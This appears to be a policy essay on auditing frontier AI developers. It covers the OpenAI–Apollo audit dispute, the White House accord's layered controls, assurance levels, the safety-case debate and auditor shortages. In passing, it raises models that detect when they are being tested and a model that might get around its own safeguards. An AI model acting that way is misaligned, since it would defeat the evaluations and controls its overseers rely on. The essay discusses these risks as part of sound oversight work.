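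Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell who is right. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't properly assess the third claim, because records of one training run don't show what other models did while working for OpenAI's staff. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

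Apollo also can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it in another way. This protects OpenAI from one person's mistake, but it also weakens the kind of evidence that mattered most at Hamaoka, where employees contradicted their company. If OpenAI won't confirm a statement, Apollo can at least report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

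None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, as thezvi points out. That was the issue in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

The agreements don't appear to include a formal back-check either. But METR and Apollo may both examine the same large training run. If they do and both can publish their findings, readers could compare two independent accounts of some of the same evidence.

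### Auditors under the White House accord and Illinois law

The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but asks for less detail. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, agreed to four layers of control:

1. technical controls that monitor models during training and use
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
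3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord creates no legal duty, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. A company could therefore look for a lenient auditor and agree on an easy test with it. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose company sells AI audits, raises the fair question of who will audit the AI auditors.

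At a meeting in early December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They may hire the auditor a month before they decide what the auditor should check. The auditor could use that time to improve the standards, if the companies allow it.

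The federal government could also do some of the checking. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A developer doesn't pay government examiners, but in a voluntary system it can still decide whether to let them examine its models.

Until Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, none of the three state laws requires large developers to get an outside audit. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended that states combine greater transparency with independent verification, but California's legislators dropped audits from SB 53 a few months later.

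### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* so that readers of an audit know how much it could have found. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions.

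They place the best current practice at level 1 and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier developers. The most advanced companies should reach level 2 soon, which would require access to more confidential information and less reliance on the company's own statements. METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems to be moving toward level 2.

At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally possible. A clean audit today therefore can't rule out the kind of deception that Chubu practised. Publishing the assurance level would at least make this clear to readers.

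Several of their other proposals deal with the auditor's incentives:

- Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers.
- Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry.
- A non-profit body would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment supports this general approach, at least for pollution measurements. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who would probably get more work if governments or companies adopted its proposals.

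### The argument over AI safety cases

Better auditors would still need adequate material to audit. Buhl and colleagues want developers to write safety cases, partly because nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries already use them. Clymer and colleagues, who also advocate safety cases, make a similar argument. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks.

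Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), safety engineers at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that most proposed AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and revise it until they retire the system. They consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it didn't crash during tests.

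This weakens the advocates' argument from experience, because if AI developers leave out the methods that other industries use, those industries' success is little evidence that the developers' own safety cases will work. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case serves only to justify a decision already made. Nimrod's safety case had much the same fault.

A developer that writes its safety case after training often has to argue that it looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find any. This is weak evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested, which strengthens the criticism of writing safety cases so late. A safety case begun earlier could also cover which behaviour the training rewarded and how the developer responded to warning signs.

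AI developers will have to rely more on tests and monitoring than aircraft makers do. Aircraft engineers can often explain why a turbine blade will survive a certain load. AI developers choose the data and rewards but don't design each resulting behaviour, so even careful records of their decisions can't support an equally strong argument for safety.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. Those aren't strong reasons for AI developers to reject the idea. Paying someone to make that argument could counter the confirmation bias that worried Leveson.

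Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York group replies that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They disagree partly about whether companies under commercial pressure would write safety cases like that or like the Nimrod one.

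### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some things secret. A description of the safeguards on an internal model could help a thief, or even the model itself, get around them. Disclosing a sudden increase in the computing power a company devotes to internal models could alert its rivals to a new project. Companies also worry that reviewers might later take what they learned to a competitor.

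Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can publish summaries and give the details to regulators and trusted reviewers. This would remove most of the risk from rivals and thieves. They acknowledge that it can't remove a company's fear that the regulator will dislike what it reads. But that fear shouldn't count as a reason for secrecy, because overseers need reports in order to object to dangerous practices.

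The expense of reviewers' salaries is a weak objection for the largest companies. Six reviewers at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about 80 minutes. Staff time and release delays could cost much more, and for a small developer even the salaries would be a significant expense. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies repeat standard tests of their internal models every 90 days or after each major update, whichever comes first, but acknowledge that some of these tests are expensive and hard to run reliably.

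The shortage of qualified people may be harder to solve. The same few organisations appear in most of the arrangements described here, and METR, for example, is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Assigning auditors at random would therefore add little independence for now. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly but warn that audits could turn into box-ticking.

Reviewers already use AI to make up for a shortage of people. Greenblatt and two METR researchers had a total of six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An overseer who uses AI to check a developer's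 report also has to check the AI system, which may come from one of the companies under review.
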